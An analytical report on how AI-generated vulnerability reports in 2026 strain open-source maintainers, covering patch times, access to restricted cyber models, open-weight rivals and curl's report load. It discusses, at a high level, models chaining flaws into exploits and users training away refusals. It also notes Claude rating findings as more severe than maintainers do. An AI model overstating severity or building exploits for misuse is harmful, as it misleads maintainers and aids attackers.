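Three in four maintainers also use AI to vet contributions, usually to summarise a change or look for errors in its logic, although about a quarter have no particular way of checking AI-assisted code. Only about a third of projects have a written policy that allows such code, and one in ten bans it. A policy takes little effort to write, but someone still has to read the submissions that ignore it, and about one in five contributors never mention that they used AI.

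### How long a fix takes

Maintainers who are short of time might take longer to release patches. The longest data series on how long patches take comes from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme of the security company Trend Micro that buys vulnerabilities from independent researchers and reports them to the software's makers, who have 120 days to release a fix. Lbath and colleagues sampled 1,417 of its 14,738 advisories and found that, among cases that were fixed, the median time to a fix stayed between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026.

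They also looked at reports that outsiders had sent to Google about its Chrome browser. The last two rows of the table come from two older studies of package collections, both cited in *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects* (Sridharkumar, Al Hajj Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026).

| Software | Data | Median time from report to fix |
|---|---|---|
| Products in the Zero Day Initiative, mostly commercial | 1,417 sampled advisories, 2016–2026 | 96 to 119 days, depending on the year |
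| Chrome | Outside reports, 2020–2023 | 50 days |
| Chrome | Outside reports, 2025 | 44 days |
| Chrome | Outside reports, 2026 | 36 to 45 days |
| npm, for JavaScript | 369 reports on 269 packages | 11 days |
| PyPI, for Python | 1,396 reports on 686 packages | About two months |

These median repair times are shorter for volunteers than for large companies, and part of the difference may be real. An npm package can be a few hundred lines long, and its author can publish a new version the same afternoon, while a company may have to test a fix on a dozen products and wait for a scheduled release. A company with a 120-day deadline also has little reason to finish in 20. But the two older studies cover the time before AI reports became common, and 41% of the PyPI vulnerabilities got a fix only after they had become public.

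The Zero Day Initiative's steady figures suggest that the growing number of reports hasn't slowed companies down so far. The median rose to 148 days in the most recent quarter, the highest in the series, but that quarter's data covers only six weeks and 28 fixed cases. None of the sampled advisories credits an AI system, so the series can show only whether AI reports have delayed other work. For Chrome reports in which the finder named an AI system, the median was 16 to 26 days. Those reports may have included better evidence, or the flaws may have been easier to fix.

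Chrome has a large paid security team, and most of the companies in the Zero Day Initiative's records have paid programmers. We can't use their medians to estimate how long a flaw goes unfixed in a library that one person maintains at weekends.

### Reports that never get a fix

All these medians also leave out unfixed reports. Suppose a funded project and a lone maintainer each receive 100 reports. The funded project fixes 90, half of them within 40 days. The lone maintainer fixes the 20 easiest, half of them within ten days, and never fixes the other 80. The median over fixed reports is 40 days for the funded project and ten for the lone maintainer, who seems to be four times as fast. If unfixed reports count as still waiting, the lone maintainer has no median, because more than half of the reports are never fixed.

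A better measure is the share of reports still open after a given time. Statisticians estimate it by going through the days on which fixes came out:

*S*(*t*) = product of (1 − *d*/*n*) over all such days up to *t*

Here *n* is the number of reports still open and under observation just before that day's fixes, and *d* is the number fixed that day. A report that arrived 30 days ago and is still open counts in *n* for its first 30 days and then drops out, so it doesn't have to count as either fixed or abandoned. In the example, the share still open would level off at 10% for the funded project and 80% for the lone maintainer.

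Medians can also mislead when the number of reports is rising. Suppose a company fixes half its reports in ten days and half in 200. If reports suddenly triple, quick fixes triple after ten days, but slow ones triple only after 200. In the meantime, three out of four fixes are quick, and the median falls to ten days although no report is fixed faster. The Zero Day Initiative sample goes by release date, so a slowdown that began in 2026 might not be fully visible until 2027.

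Sridharkumar and colleagues investigated what happens to vulnerabilities that take a long time to be published. They started with 20,951 public vulnerabilities that had left an earlier trace on GitHub, a website where many open-source projects keep their code. For 15.4% of them, more than a year had passed between the first trace and publication in the US National Vulnerability Database. The researchers reconstructed the history of 94 of these cases by hand, which took about three hours each.

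The median time to a patch in this sample was nine days, while the median time to publication was 619 days. In 65 of the 94 cases, the project had fixed the flaw long before its entry appeared in the database. Such a delay matters less than a missing patch, but users who don't know that an update fixes a vulnerability have less reason to install it, and an attacker can read the change in the public code and work out what it repairs.

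The nine-day figure is another median that covers only fixed cases. For 22 of the 94 vulnerabilities, the researchers found a report but no trace of a patch, and these became public an average of 714 days after the report. Six more got a patch only after publication, on average 708 days after the report. The sample also misses the most neglected projects, since it includes only flaws for which somebody obtained a CVE record.

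### Why fixes wait

The researchers attributed just four of the 94 cases to a lack of resources and two to a lack of expertise. They found 16 cases in inactive projects and 27 in which the maintainers had misjudged the report's importance or put other work first. In ten cases the first fix was incomplete, and in eight the developers disagreed about what to do.

This doesn't show that time and money hardly matter, because the researchers could only use what people had written on GitHub, and a maintainer with no time may not write anything. By definition, nobody is spending time on an inactive project. Some of the 27 cases also look like shortages of time that were labelled as something else. The maintainers of Glances, a program for monitoring computers, accepted a report in February 2017 and planned a fix for the next version, but they postponed it from version to version until July 2021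 while they worked on other features.

Where a lack of resources was visible, it was often mundane. A fix for python-tuf, a library that protects software updates, waited about four months for someone to write the tests, and the project manager asked whether an intern could do it. A maintainer of Etherpad, a shared text editor, wrote "I'm not clever enough to resolve this" and asked for an expert. That patch took 17 months. More hours would have helped python-tuf, but Etherpad needed someone with particular skills.

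There is very little data on how the time to patch a flaw varies with a project's size or funding. A fair comparison would need reports of similar severity and quality, sent in the same way to projects with different numbers of paid and unpaid maintainers, and would have to include flaws that remain unfixed. Neither Lbath and colleagues nor Sridharkumar and colleagues divide their cases this way, so the claim that underfunded projects are slower to fix the same flaw is plausible but largely untested.

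The nearest available evidence is a Linux Foundation survey from the summer of 2026 of 308 people who work on security in companies and open-source projects. OpenSSF's *The AI Security Gap Hiding in Software Maintenance* (2026) reports that 43% of teams with a dedicated security team or role for AI threats fixed most new alerts right away, compared with 23% of the others. Only 30% of teams had such a role. These teams are probably richer and better organised in other ways, so the role itself may explain only part of the difference. The answers are self-reported, and the post's writer runs ActiveState, one of the survey's sponsors.

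When the respondents explained why they put off fixes, 28% named the risk of breaking something and 22% named lack of time. Many of them were downstream users deciding whether to install an existing update, but a maintainer who writes a fix faces the same risk. Good tests reduce that risk, so a project that couldn't find anyone to write them will have more reason to hesitate over a patch, even a ready-made one.

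## Who can use the restricted models, and how long the restriction lasts

A maintainer with no time to write tests or patches could hand some of that work to a strong AI model, if the model's developer allows it. When Project Glasswing began in early April 2026, nearly all the partners Anthropic named were very large companies: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorgan Chase, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. The other was the Linux Foundation, which was to pass access on to open-source maintainers. In *Introducing Project Glasswing*, the foundation's chief executive, Zemlin (2026), promised that maintainers would get the tools for free. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits, which pay for running the model, as well as donations to open-source foundations. The credits were for the whole programme, so we can't infer from the total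 how much small projects received.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. According to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), most of them provide critical infrastructure such as power, water and healthcare, and many make software that other organisations depend on. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. An attack on many small software libraries could affect as many. But new members also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, which is easier for a hospital group with a security department than for a maintainer working alone. In the same announcement, Anthropic acknowledged that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need tools this strong.

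Later that month, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, and Fable 5, the version that Anthropic sells to the public with its riskier cyber abilities blocked. In practice the order shut out all users, as the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, points out. The Next Web (2026) reported that about 200 firms had been using Mythos through Glasswing. Around 100 US organisations regained access to Mythos within weeks, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*.

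Anthropic then widened access in steps. From 21 August, companies on its Enterprise plan could use Mythos 5 to scan their own code through Claude Security (Anthropic, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). Individual maintainers could not apply for Mythos until October, about six weeks after those companies and six months after the launch partners. So it is largely true that access in the first half-year went mainly to organisations with money and security staff, except for projects that a foundation or Anthropic itself helped.

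### What a lone maintainer can get now

OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, started at almost the same time. It gives vetted defenders models that refuse less security work. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (16 April 2026) introduced the first organisations in the programme, including open-source security teams. IT Digest's *OpenAI Expands Trusted Access for Cyber to Strengthen Global Defense Ecosystem* reports that OpenAI also set aside $10 million in credits.

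Trusted Access is now part of Daybreak, which had 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces by September, about ten times as many as Glasswing had in June. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support for defenders with small budgets, starting in the United States. The priorities include open-source maintainers, water utilities, local governments and community banks. The application form, OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits*, does not guarantee funding or access to any model.

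Both companies sort approved users into tiers, and individuals can apply only for the lowest. The table shows what a maintainer who applies alone could get at the start of December 2026, based on the terms in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* and OpenAI's published terms for Daybreak.

| | Anthropic: Defense Access | OpenAI: Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Models that refuse less | Claude Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna |
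| Work it is meant for | Triaging and validating vulnerabilities, analysing malware, responding to attacks | Triaging vulnerabilities, reviewing code, analysing malware, checking patches |
| For organisations only | Developing exploits, testing systems by attacking them | Specialised cyber models; fewer refusals from GPT-6.2 Astra, the strongest general model |
| What the applicant needs | Paid plan, government photo ID, possibly a live selfie, multi-factor login | Paid plan, identity check, physical security key, age of at least 18 |
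| Decision | Usually within two days | Case by case |

Anthropic offers a verified individual its strongest cyber model with some safeguards still on. OpenAI keeps its strongest ones for organisations, with a few exceptions that individuals can't apply for. Access to Mythos also costs money. According to the October version of Anthropic's terms, users on the cheapest paid plan have to buy extra credits for every Mythos request, while those on the next plan can use up to half of their weekly allowance on Mythos and Fable combined.

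People without approval can still use Anthropic's public models to review code, look for vulnerabilities in their own source code and patch known flaws, though the models may refuse to analyse malware or check whether an exploit works. OpenAI's standard safeguards also allow code review and patching. So an unapproved maintainer can get a list of possible vulnerabilities and draft fixes, but the model may refuse to say whether a particular crash would let an attacker take over the machine. That answer can determine whether the maintainer spends a weekend fixing the flaw or leaves it for the next release.

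Applying also takes time. For a maintainer who has 33 minutes a week for security, as estimated from Tidelift's figures, an hour of forms and identity checks would take up nearly two weeks of that time. OpenAI also requires a physical key. From 15 December, Anthropic will require logins that a fake website can't capture, so a password with a text-message code will no longer be enough. Some maintainers work under a pseudonym and may not want to show their passport to an AI company.

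Identity checks make it harder for attackers to get access, though they might not stop a government with good forgers. If control of an important project were enough to qualify, Jia Tan, the attacker behind the XZ Utils backdoor, would have qualified easily.

### How access worked for curl and Apache

The launch offer didn't work as planned for curl. Alpha-Omega, a Linux Foundation project that funds open-source security, offered Stenberg access to Mythos, and he signed the contract. After weeks without access, Alpha-Omega's side proposed that someone who already had the model scan curl and send him a report. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg writes that the difference didn't matter much to him because he wouldn't have had much time to try different prompts anyway.

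The report arrived on 6 May and covered 178,000 lines of code. It listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After some hours of work, curl's security team accepted one and rated it low severity. Three were false alarms about behaviour that curl documents, and one was an ordinary bug. The report also described about twenty other bugs, nearly all of them real.

Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was mostly marketing. Other AI tools had led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, and to a dozen or more CVE records. But as he acknowledges, those tools were used first and found the easy bugs, so the comparison is unfair to Mythos. His post shows that a project without access to Mythos could find most of the bugs that AI was able to find in it at the time. A single scan, even with the best model, is a poor substitute for months of searching.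 People who kept searching curl after the Mythos report soon helped bring the total for the next release to 18 vulnerabilities, one of them 25 years old, according to SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl*.

Joining OSS Scanner in the autumn was much easier and took only a short request on GitHub. Stenberg still had to turn the 45 candidates into separate issues, using a script and a lot of manual work. He spread this over several days to avoid swamping the team. He is considering leaving the programme if the findings stay so trivial.

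The Apache Software Foundation did more of the work centrally. Its *Security scanning at Foundation scale* describes how two of its teams joined Glasswing and scanned 230 repositories (separate collections of code) with Mythos 5 in three days in August. Beforehand, the committees that run 75 Apache projects had each written a threat model, which describes what the software is supposed to protect and what it is designed to trust. Without one, a scanner may report that an administrator can delete files, even though the project intends this. Scans with a threat model cost about a fifth less and produced fewer pointless findings.

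Each finding reached the project with a draft patch that a separate process had reviewed. The foundation also ranked the findings by priority, based on how people use the software, so that maintainers didn't spend time on flaws in code that never runs. Apache's volunteers didn't have to apply for the model, learn to use it or pay for it, but they did have to write the threat models and will have to review the patches. The foundation hasn't reported how many of the findings the projects have fixed. This route is open only to projects that belong to a foundation with its own staff, and many small libraries don't.

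### When partners could not share what they found

In its first weeks, Glasswing required partners to keep their findings confidential, which could have hurt projects outside it. A company that found a flaw in an open-source library while scanning its own product might have protected itself and left the library's other users exposed.

Anthropic relaxed its confidentiality rule in May 2026. Partners may now share vulnerability findings with security teams at other companies, industry bodies, government agencies, open-source maintainers, journalists and the public, as long as they follow coordinated disclosure rules. Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting* quotes an Anthropic spokesperson as saying that the partners themselves had asked for confidentiality. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic member of Congress, had written to Anthropic's chief executive that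 no contract should stop an organisation from warning others about urgent risks.

The new rule permits sharing but doesn't require it. A company that depends on a library has a reason to report a flaw upstream, because otherwise it has to maintain its own patch and merge it into every new version. But a partner may prefer to patch its copy quietly when the upstream project is slow or nobody answers. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* notes that the partners still see the results first and decide what to pass on. More sharing gives maintainers more warnings, but also more reports to triage.

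### Owners' disclosures grew fastest

CVE records provide the broadest evidence on who has gained. Lbath and colleagues counted 89,749 new records from January to October 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. Records that companies and projects issued for their own software grew by a factor of 2.8, while those from third parties, such as researchers and bug bounty programmes, grew by a factor of 1.6. If every record belongs to one of these two groups, the owners' share rose from about 55% to 68%. This reversed the pattern since 2022, in which third-party records had grown faster.

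Lbath and colleagues think that the owners of code have gained the most from AI so far. There is good reason to expect this, because owners know what the program is supposed to do, already have the tests and equipment to run it, and can release a fix without having to persuade anyone that the flaw is real. An outsider has to find the right contact, prove the flaw and wait. Companies that used Claude Security patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in its first three weeks, much faster than volunteers patched the flaws that Anthropic reported to them. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to companies fixing their own code. The companies were using Opus 4.7, which was on general sale.

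But the organisation that issues a record often didn't find the flaw. curl, for instance, issued the record for the flaw that Luna Tong reported. Some of the growth in owners' records must also come from flaws that outsiders found, but we can't tell how much from the 2.8 figure.

Changes in record-keeping could also affect the total. Two thirds of the total increase came from six issuers: GitHub, VulnCheck, Oracle, the Linux kernel, Chrome and Microsoft. If one of them starts numbering more kinds of bugs, the total can jump even if nobody finds anything new. curl has done the opposite by raising its bar for what counts as a vulnerability.

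Timing may also explain why owners appear to be ahead. An outsider's finding may spend months under embargo, while an owner can find, fix and publish a flaw in the same week. Outsiders may therefore have found many more flaws in 2026 than their records show. If so, owners are ahead mainly because they can get flaws fixed, which would still be an advantage.

Restricted models probably explain only part of the increase. Mosk estimates that Glasswing members had a rise of 120% relative to Chinese firms and 40% relative to other large firms. Together, these estimates suggest that large firms without Mythos also had a rise of about 57% relative to Chinese firms (2.2 / 1.4 = 1.57). These large firms could use the same public models as any maintainer, but they also had people to run them and write the fixes.

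An unpaid maintainer also owns their code and could in principle gain in the same way. The CVE figures can't show whether this has happened, because they aren't broken down by project size or income. GitHub, for example, issues CVE records at the request of both one-person projects and large companies.

Restriction hasn't kept new people from finding vulnerabilities. Lbath and colleagues found 10,326 people or groups credited in CVE records from January to October 2026, up from 3,987 a year earlier, although fewer than half of all records name a finder. First-time finders received 70% of the credits, compared with 51% in 2025, after that share had fallen for several years. The simplest explanation is that public and open-weight models have made the work accessible to beginners, although some first-time finders may be experienced people who hadn't been credited before. Small projects therefore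 receive reports from strangers who have no track record to judge them by.

### The case for holding the models back

Anthropic's main argument is that defenders need a head start. If partners can search the most important software before criminals have a comparable model, many of the flaws will be fixed by the time the criminals start looking. Anthropic thinks that once such a model is released without safeguards, it will soon be much cheaper and easier for almost anyone to exploit flawed software.

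The argument for restriction depends more on the ability to exploit flaws than on the ability to find them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, separates the two skills and calls Mythos Preview a major advance in exploit development. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) says this skill was one of Anthropic's main reasons for not releasing the model. In Anthropic's tests, the model could turn separate flaws into small footholds and combine these into a complete attack. Computing reported that when the internet company Cloudflare, a Glasswing partner, compared models on its own systems, other leading models found some of the same bugs but couldn't turn them into working exploits.

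If that is right, restriction hinders maintainers less than attackers, because a criminal needs a working exploit, while a maintainer can fix an out-of-bounds write (a program storing data past the end of the space reserved for it) without knowing how to use it to attack a customer. Exploits help maintainers decide which flaws are urgent, but somebody else can produce the exploit and send it, as Tong did for curl.

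Anthropic also shares Mythos's results without giving direct access to the model. Users of Claude Security and of partners' products can receive a list of flaws or a suggested patch, but can't ask Mythos for an attack. Anthropic considers this much less risky than direct access, because a malicious user can't steer a conversation with the model. However, neglected software benefits only if someone chooses to scan it, and a company that scans only code it owns won't scan an abandoned library.

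There is little evidence that restricting models prevents attacks. Lbath and colleagues graded 15 proposed defences and rated the evidence for model access controls as weak, because nobody has measured an effect on misuse. Such an effect would be hard to measure, since it consists of attacks that didn't happen.

### The case for openness

Hugging Face, which hosts open models and so has a stake in the question, argued the opposite two weeks after Glasswing began. Its *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) argues that Mythos is effective because of the whole system around it, which combines a lot of computing power, training on software data, and tools that let the model probe code and test patches. The paper says others can build such systems from smaller models, so withholding one model would do little to stop capable attackers, while open tools would give defenders the same abilities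 and let them see how the tools work. It adds that many people can check, fix and distribute open code, whereas only the vendor can repair a closed program.

The R Street Institute argues that when a company or government chooses who gets a tool, it tends to choose big organisations, leaving small ones exposed. In the institute's example, a bank and an attacker have the same model, and the bank wins because it can scan its own source code while the attacker can only probe from outside.

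This example doesn't apply to open source. Anyone can download the code of curl or XZ Utils, so an attacker with the same model can run the same scan as the maintainer. The maintainer's remaining advantage is being able to remove a flaw for good, which helps little if they don't have time.

Tests by Aisle, the security company that reported 160 issues to curl, are the best-known evidence that small open models are good enough. According to the R Street Institute, all eight models that Aisle tried detected a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos. One of them used 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost 11 cents per million tokens (word fragments). Another small model worked out the core of a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, a similar operating system known for its security.

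However, Aisle gave the models the relevant code, whereas Mythos had to find the flaws in entire operating systems. A model that recognises a flaw when shown the right function may still be useless as a scanner if it also flags sound code. Suppose a model scans curl's 176,000 lines in 1,760 pieces of 100 lines, and only one piece contains a flaw. If the model always recognises that flaw but also flags 5% of the sound pieces, it will produce 88 false alarms. At three hours of triage each, a maintainer would spend 264 hours on them. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, it would still be about 53 hours.

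This doesn't refute Hugging Face's point that the system matters more than the model. Even if all of curl came to three million tokens, reading it once with the small model would cost 33 cents. A hundred readings would cost $33, and a second program could try to trigger each suspected flaw before a human sees it. Lbath and colleagues note that in October 2026, a published set of tools running on the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro searched a company's working codebase, and 94.5% of its reports were correct. So by then, open models could find flaws accurately without being told where to look, which Aisle's tests in the spring hadn't established.

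### How long the head start lasted

On 2 June Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. Eleven days later the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that did about as well as Mythos when pointed at particular pieces of code, according to SecureWorld's *Alert*. In August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, whose training included practice on cyber tasks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of how well models can find known vulnerabilities. Mythos Preview had scored 83.1%, and Opus 4.6, a public model of the time, 66.6%.

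The closest comparison on exploits comes from Anthropic. On a benchmark of flaws in browser engines, the parts of browsers that display web pages and run their scripts, GLM-5.3 produced a complete working exploit in 12% of 410 attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos Preview. If both models made 410 attempts, the usual margin of error on the difference is

1.96 × √(0.12 × 0.88/410 + 0.14 × 0.86/410) ≈ 0.046

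or about 4.6 percentage points. The gap of two points is well within it, so GLM-5.3 could be slightly better than Mythos Preview or noticeably worse. Repeated attempts at the same flaw also tend to succeed or fail together, which makes the true margin wider.

GLM-5.3 appeared four months after Mythos Preview, but the delay is longer by other measures. All the figures in the table are from Lbath and colleagues, who also collected other evaluators' estimates.

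| What is compared | How far open-weight models are behind |
|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview on browser exploits | 4 months |
| GLM-5.3 and the best US models, according to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | About 4 months |
| Estimates by the UK AI Security Institute and Epoch AI | 4 to 7 months |
| Scores on twelve security benchmarks | About 8 months (range 5.4 to 10) |
| First documented unaided search of real software with mostly correct results | About 10 months |
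| The same, with an expert's accuracy | About 14 months |

The last two rows are upper limits because a model counts only after somebody has tried it on real software and published the results. The benchmark rows may be too low because developers can train for a benchmark, and high scores don't guarantee success on large, messy programs. In its own tests of finding flaws, the security company Semgrep found that GLM-5.3 matched Opus 4.8, an older public Claude model, at about a seventh of the cost, but trailed the best current models (*GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results at a fraction of the cost*). No open-weight model had yet matched Mythos Preview's accuracy on heavily checked code. A fair estimate of the lead is four to eight months, though it is probably longer for the hardest targets.

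The length of the lead also depends on whether other developers hold their models back. Z.ai gave GLM-5.3 to selected partners before it released the weights. An expert on Chinese AI told Baptista and Chen that, as far as he knew, no Chinese lab had previously given safety publicly as a reason for such a delay. But once a developer releases the weights, it cannot take them back, and users can try to train away the model's refusals.

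Defenders can stay some months ahead of attackers as long as the leading companies keep improving their models and restricting the best ones. By the time an open model caught up with Mythos Preview, approved users had Mythos 5, and they have since received 5.1 and 5.2. Each new model gives defenders a chance to find flaws a few months before attackers can.

### Whether small projects could use the time

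The first head start ended before most lone maintainers could use Mythos. Anthropic opened the model to individual applicants in October, about two months after the appearance of GLM-5.3, which could have given attackers similar capabilities. Maintainers who got access this way received a newer version of Mythos, which may have put them ahead again.

Even a maintainer who had Mythos on the first day would have needed time to act on the results. At 33 minutes of security work a week, a maintainer has about nine and a half hours in four months and about 19 in eight. At the rates in the earlier backlog example, a complete and mostly accurate report takes 2.8 hours on average, so the maintainer could deal with three reports in four months or seven in eight. If the reports were accurate but came without tests or patches, the maintainer could deal with only one in four months, or two or three in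 eight. A batch of 45 candidates like the one curl received in November would take more than four years, even if every report were complete.

A longer restriction wouldn't change this much. Doubling the head start from four months to eight would give such a maintainer time for four more fixes. Halving the work per report would have the same effect, and unlike a delay, it would keep helping after attackers have caught up. Apache's scans reduced that work somewhat by supplying reviewed patches and putting the urgent ones first.

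Open release would help people who have time but can't get approval. Some live in countries Anthropic doesn't serve, and some won't show identification. Others want to repair a library they don't maintain, but OpenAI's rules limit Daybreak to systems users own, operate or have explicit permission to test. A volunteer who finds an abandoned library has nobody to ask for permission, although running their own copy of it may count as operating it. A Linux distribution's packagers could use an open Mythos to maintain dozens of such libraries.

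Running an open-weight model still costs money. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters, far too many for an ordinary home computer, so most volunteers would have to rent a machine or pay a company to run it.

Open release would do less for maintainers who have no spare time, and could make things worse for them. They can already search their own code with public models, and a stronger model would mostly give them a longer list of bugs to fix. Thousands of strangers could run the same search and report what they found, and attackers could run it without telling anyone. A few maintainers would benefit because the stronger model writes better patches, but they would still have to review and test each patch and publish a release. An Apache-style scan that comes with tested patches would help maintainers without spare time more than access to the model itself.

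## Whether reports arrive faster than small projects can fix them

Even when a scan comes with tested patches, someone still has to deal with the results. The best public record of what happens next is a dashboard where Anthropic (2026) tracks the flaws its models find in open-source code. The table gives the totals for 2 November 2026.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 |
| Outside security firms reviewed | 6,376 |
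| The firms confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Maintainers received, across 680 projects | 5,087 |
| Maintainers responded to | 3,635 |
| Maintainers patched | 629 |

Not every finding went through these stages in order. The firms had confirmed only 1,862 of the reported findings. Anthropic sent the other 3,225 without an outside check, sometimes at the maintainers' request. So about 4,100 confirmed findings had not yet gone to a maintainer, and nobody outside Anthropic had looked at some 28,000 of the candidates. This queue is about seven times as long as the one at the projects. Many of the candidates may be false or already known, but if Anthropic could check them faster, maintainers would have far more to deal with than they do now.

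Anthropic's dashboard opened on 22 May. Coopersmith (2026), an Oracle engineer, recorded its first figures in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*: 1,596 reports to 281 projects and 97 patches. We can use these figures to work out rates.

| | 22 May | 2 November | Average change per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports sent | 1,596 | 5,087 | +21.3 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 | +3.2 |
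| Not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 | +18.0 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% | |

The number of reports without a patch tripled, even though the share with one doubled. Between six and seven new reports arrived for every patch that maintainers released. At 3.2 patches a day, maintainers would need nearly four years to patch the existing reports, even if no new ones arrived.

The pace of patching also hardly changed. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, found 421 patches on the dashboard in late August. That works out to about 3.4 patches a day up to then and 3.1 a day afterwards, even though maintainers had more and more open reports. The simplest explanation is that they were already doing as much as they could. They may also have fixed the easy flaws first. The number of candidates grew from 26,153 to 37,966 in about ten weeks, much faster than in the summer.

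The figure of 5,087 understates how many reports maintainers had to read, because it leaves out duplicates that they also received. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the total fell between October and November because Anthropic discovered that many reports repeated its own earlier findings and stopped counting them.

Anthropic said in May that some maintainers had asked it to slow down because they needed more time to write patches. It also acknowledged that even its fairly slow pace was adding to an overloaded system. It now considers how many reports a project already has before sending more, so its 21 reports a day is a deliberately limited rate.

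### Is 12% a fair figure?

Many of the reports are recent, which can't explain most of the shortfall in patches. Anthropic normally gives maintainers 90 days before it publishes the details, and the 1,596 reports from before 22 May were all at least 164 days old by November. Even if every one of the 629 patches had fixed one of those early reports, about 60% of those reports would still have had no known patch. Anthropic later withdrew some findings, so this minimum could be slightly lower.

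Anthropic also misses an unknown number of fixes. Maintainers often repair a flaw without publishing an advisory or answering the email, and the company then relies on Claude to spot the change in the code.

Some reports don't require a patch. The firms count a finding as confirmed if the bug is real, even if the maintainer already knows about it or has good reason not to fix it. For example, the bug may affect only code that ordinary users can't reach, or fall outside the project's threat model.

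Claude also tends to rate its findings as more serious than maintainers do. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared the findings that both had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Maintainers mostly give a rating when they publish an advisory, so the findings they never rated are probably even less serious. Maintainers who put off fixing trivial flaws aren't necessarily overwhelmed.

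A rough calculation shows how much these objections matter. If half of the reports deserve no patch, maintainers have patched 25% of the rest. If Anthropic has also missed half of all fixes, they have patched 50%. Both assumptions are generous, and maintainers have fixed half of what they should only if both are true.

The records are hard to check. Besides the totals, Anthropic keeps a ledger with an entry for each finding. At first, an entry shows little more than a code that outsiders can later use to verify the details. Garrity (2026), in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, found only 27 fixed flaws there in June, when Anthropic had claimed 88 advisories. The ledger lacked the one CVE record Anthropic had named when it announced Glasswing, for a flaw in FreeBSD. By late August the ledger listed 202 fixed findings, in 113 projects, while the dashboard listed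 421. Anthropic had also withdrawn 245 findings.

Timing probably explains part of the mismatch, since Anthropic had updated the ledger only twice and reveals a flaw's details some weeks after the patch. The FreeBSD record has since appeared. But if the ledger was right and the dashboard wrong, maintainers had fixed only half as many flaws as Anthropic thought, and the backlog was worse than it appeared. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) found the small number of patches suspicious and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures it wouldn't document.

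Garrity also found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. The longer a candidate waits in Anthropic's queue, the more likely somebody else is to find it first. The maintainer then has to spend time working out that the reported flaw is already known.

### curl's reports got better, and the work grew

curl has the best-documented history of any project receiving AI reports, and its first problem was nonsense. A slide deck by Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, picks apart a typical example. The function that supposedly contained the flaw did not exist, the crash never happened, and the debugger output was invented.

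Before such reports became common, about one submission in six was a real vulnerability. In 2025 the share fell to one in 20 or 30, according to *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026). curl had paid for valid reports for six years but stopped on 1 February 2026 to remove the incentive.

Nearly all the nonsense reports then disappeared, but other reports kept coming. In *The pressure*, written in May, Stenberg put the rate at more than one a day, twice the 2025 rate and four to five times the 2024 rate. Ending the payments may have driven away people who were only after money, but the models had also improved, and it's hard to tell which did more to reduce the nonsense.

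The table converts these ratios into rough monthly numbers, using one report a day for 2026 and assuming that the old rate of one in six still held in 2024.

| | Reports a month | Share that were vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 6 to 8 | About 1 in 6 | About 1 |
| 2025 | 15 | 1 in 20 to 30 | Less than 1 |
| Spring 2026 | 30 | About 1 in 6 | About 5 |

The number of reports doubled between 2025 and 2026, but the number of real vulnerabilities rose at least sixfold. The 2026 estimate may be low, because in May curl had already confirmed twelve vulnerabilities, a project record, about halfway to its next release. Each one needed a fix, an advisory and a CVE record, whereas most reports in 2025 only had to be rejected.

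Even reports that turn out not to be vulnerabilities take longer to assess than they used to. Stenberg says that a report now takes hours or days to assess, and that good reports take longer than bad ones. Once the team understands a flaw, fixing it is usually quick. About another 43% of the reports in 2026 described ordinary bugs, which someone also had to fix.

The maintainers refused all vulnerability reports in July, and no emergency came up. Stenberg called the month a "summer of bliss" and wrote that the team caught up on neglected work and enjoyed programming again. Paying customers could still get help, but no company signed up for a support contract because of the break. But a pause like this mostly postpones the work, and in early October the team announced that the next release would fix 22 vulnerabilities. Later that month, the team stopped handling minor flaws in private.

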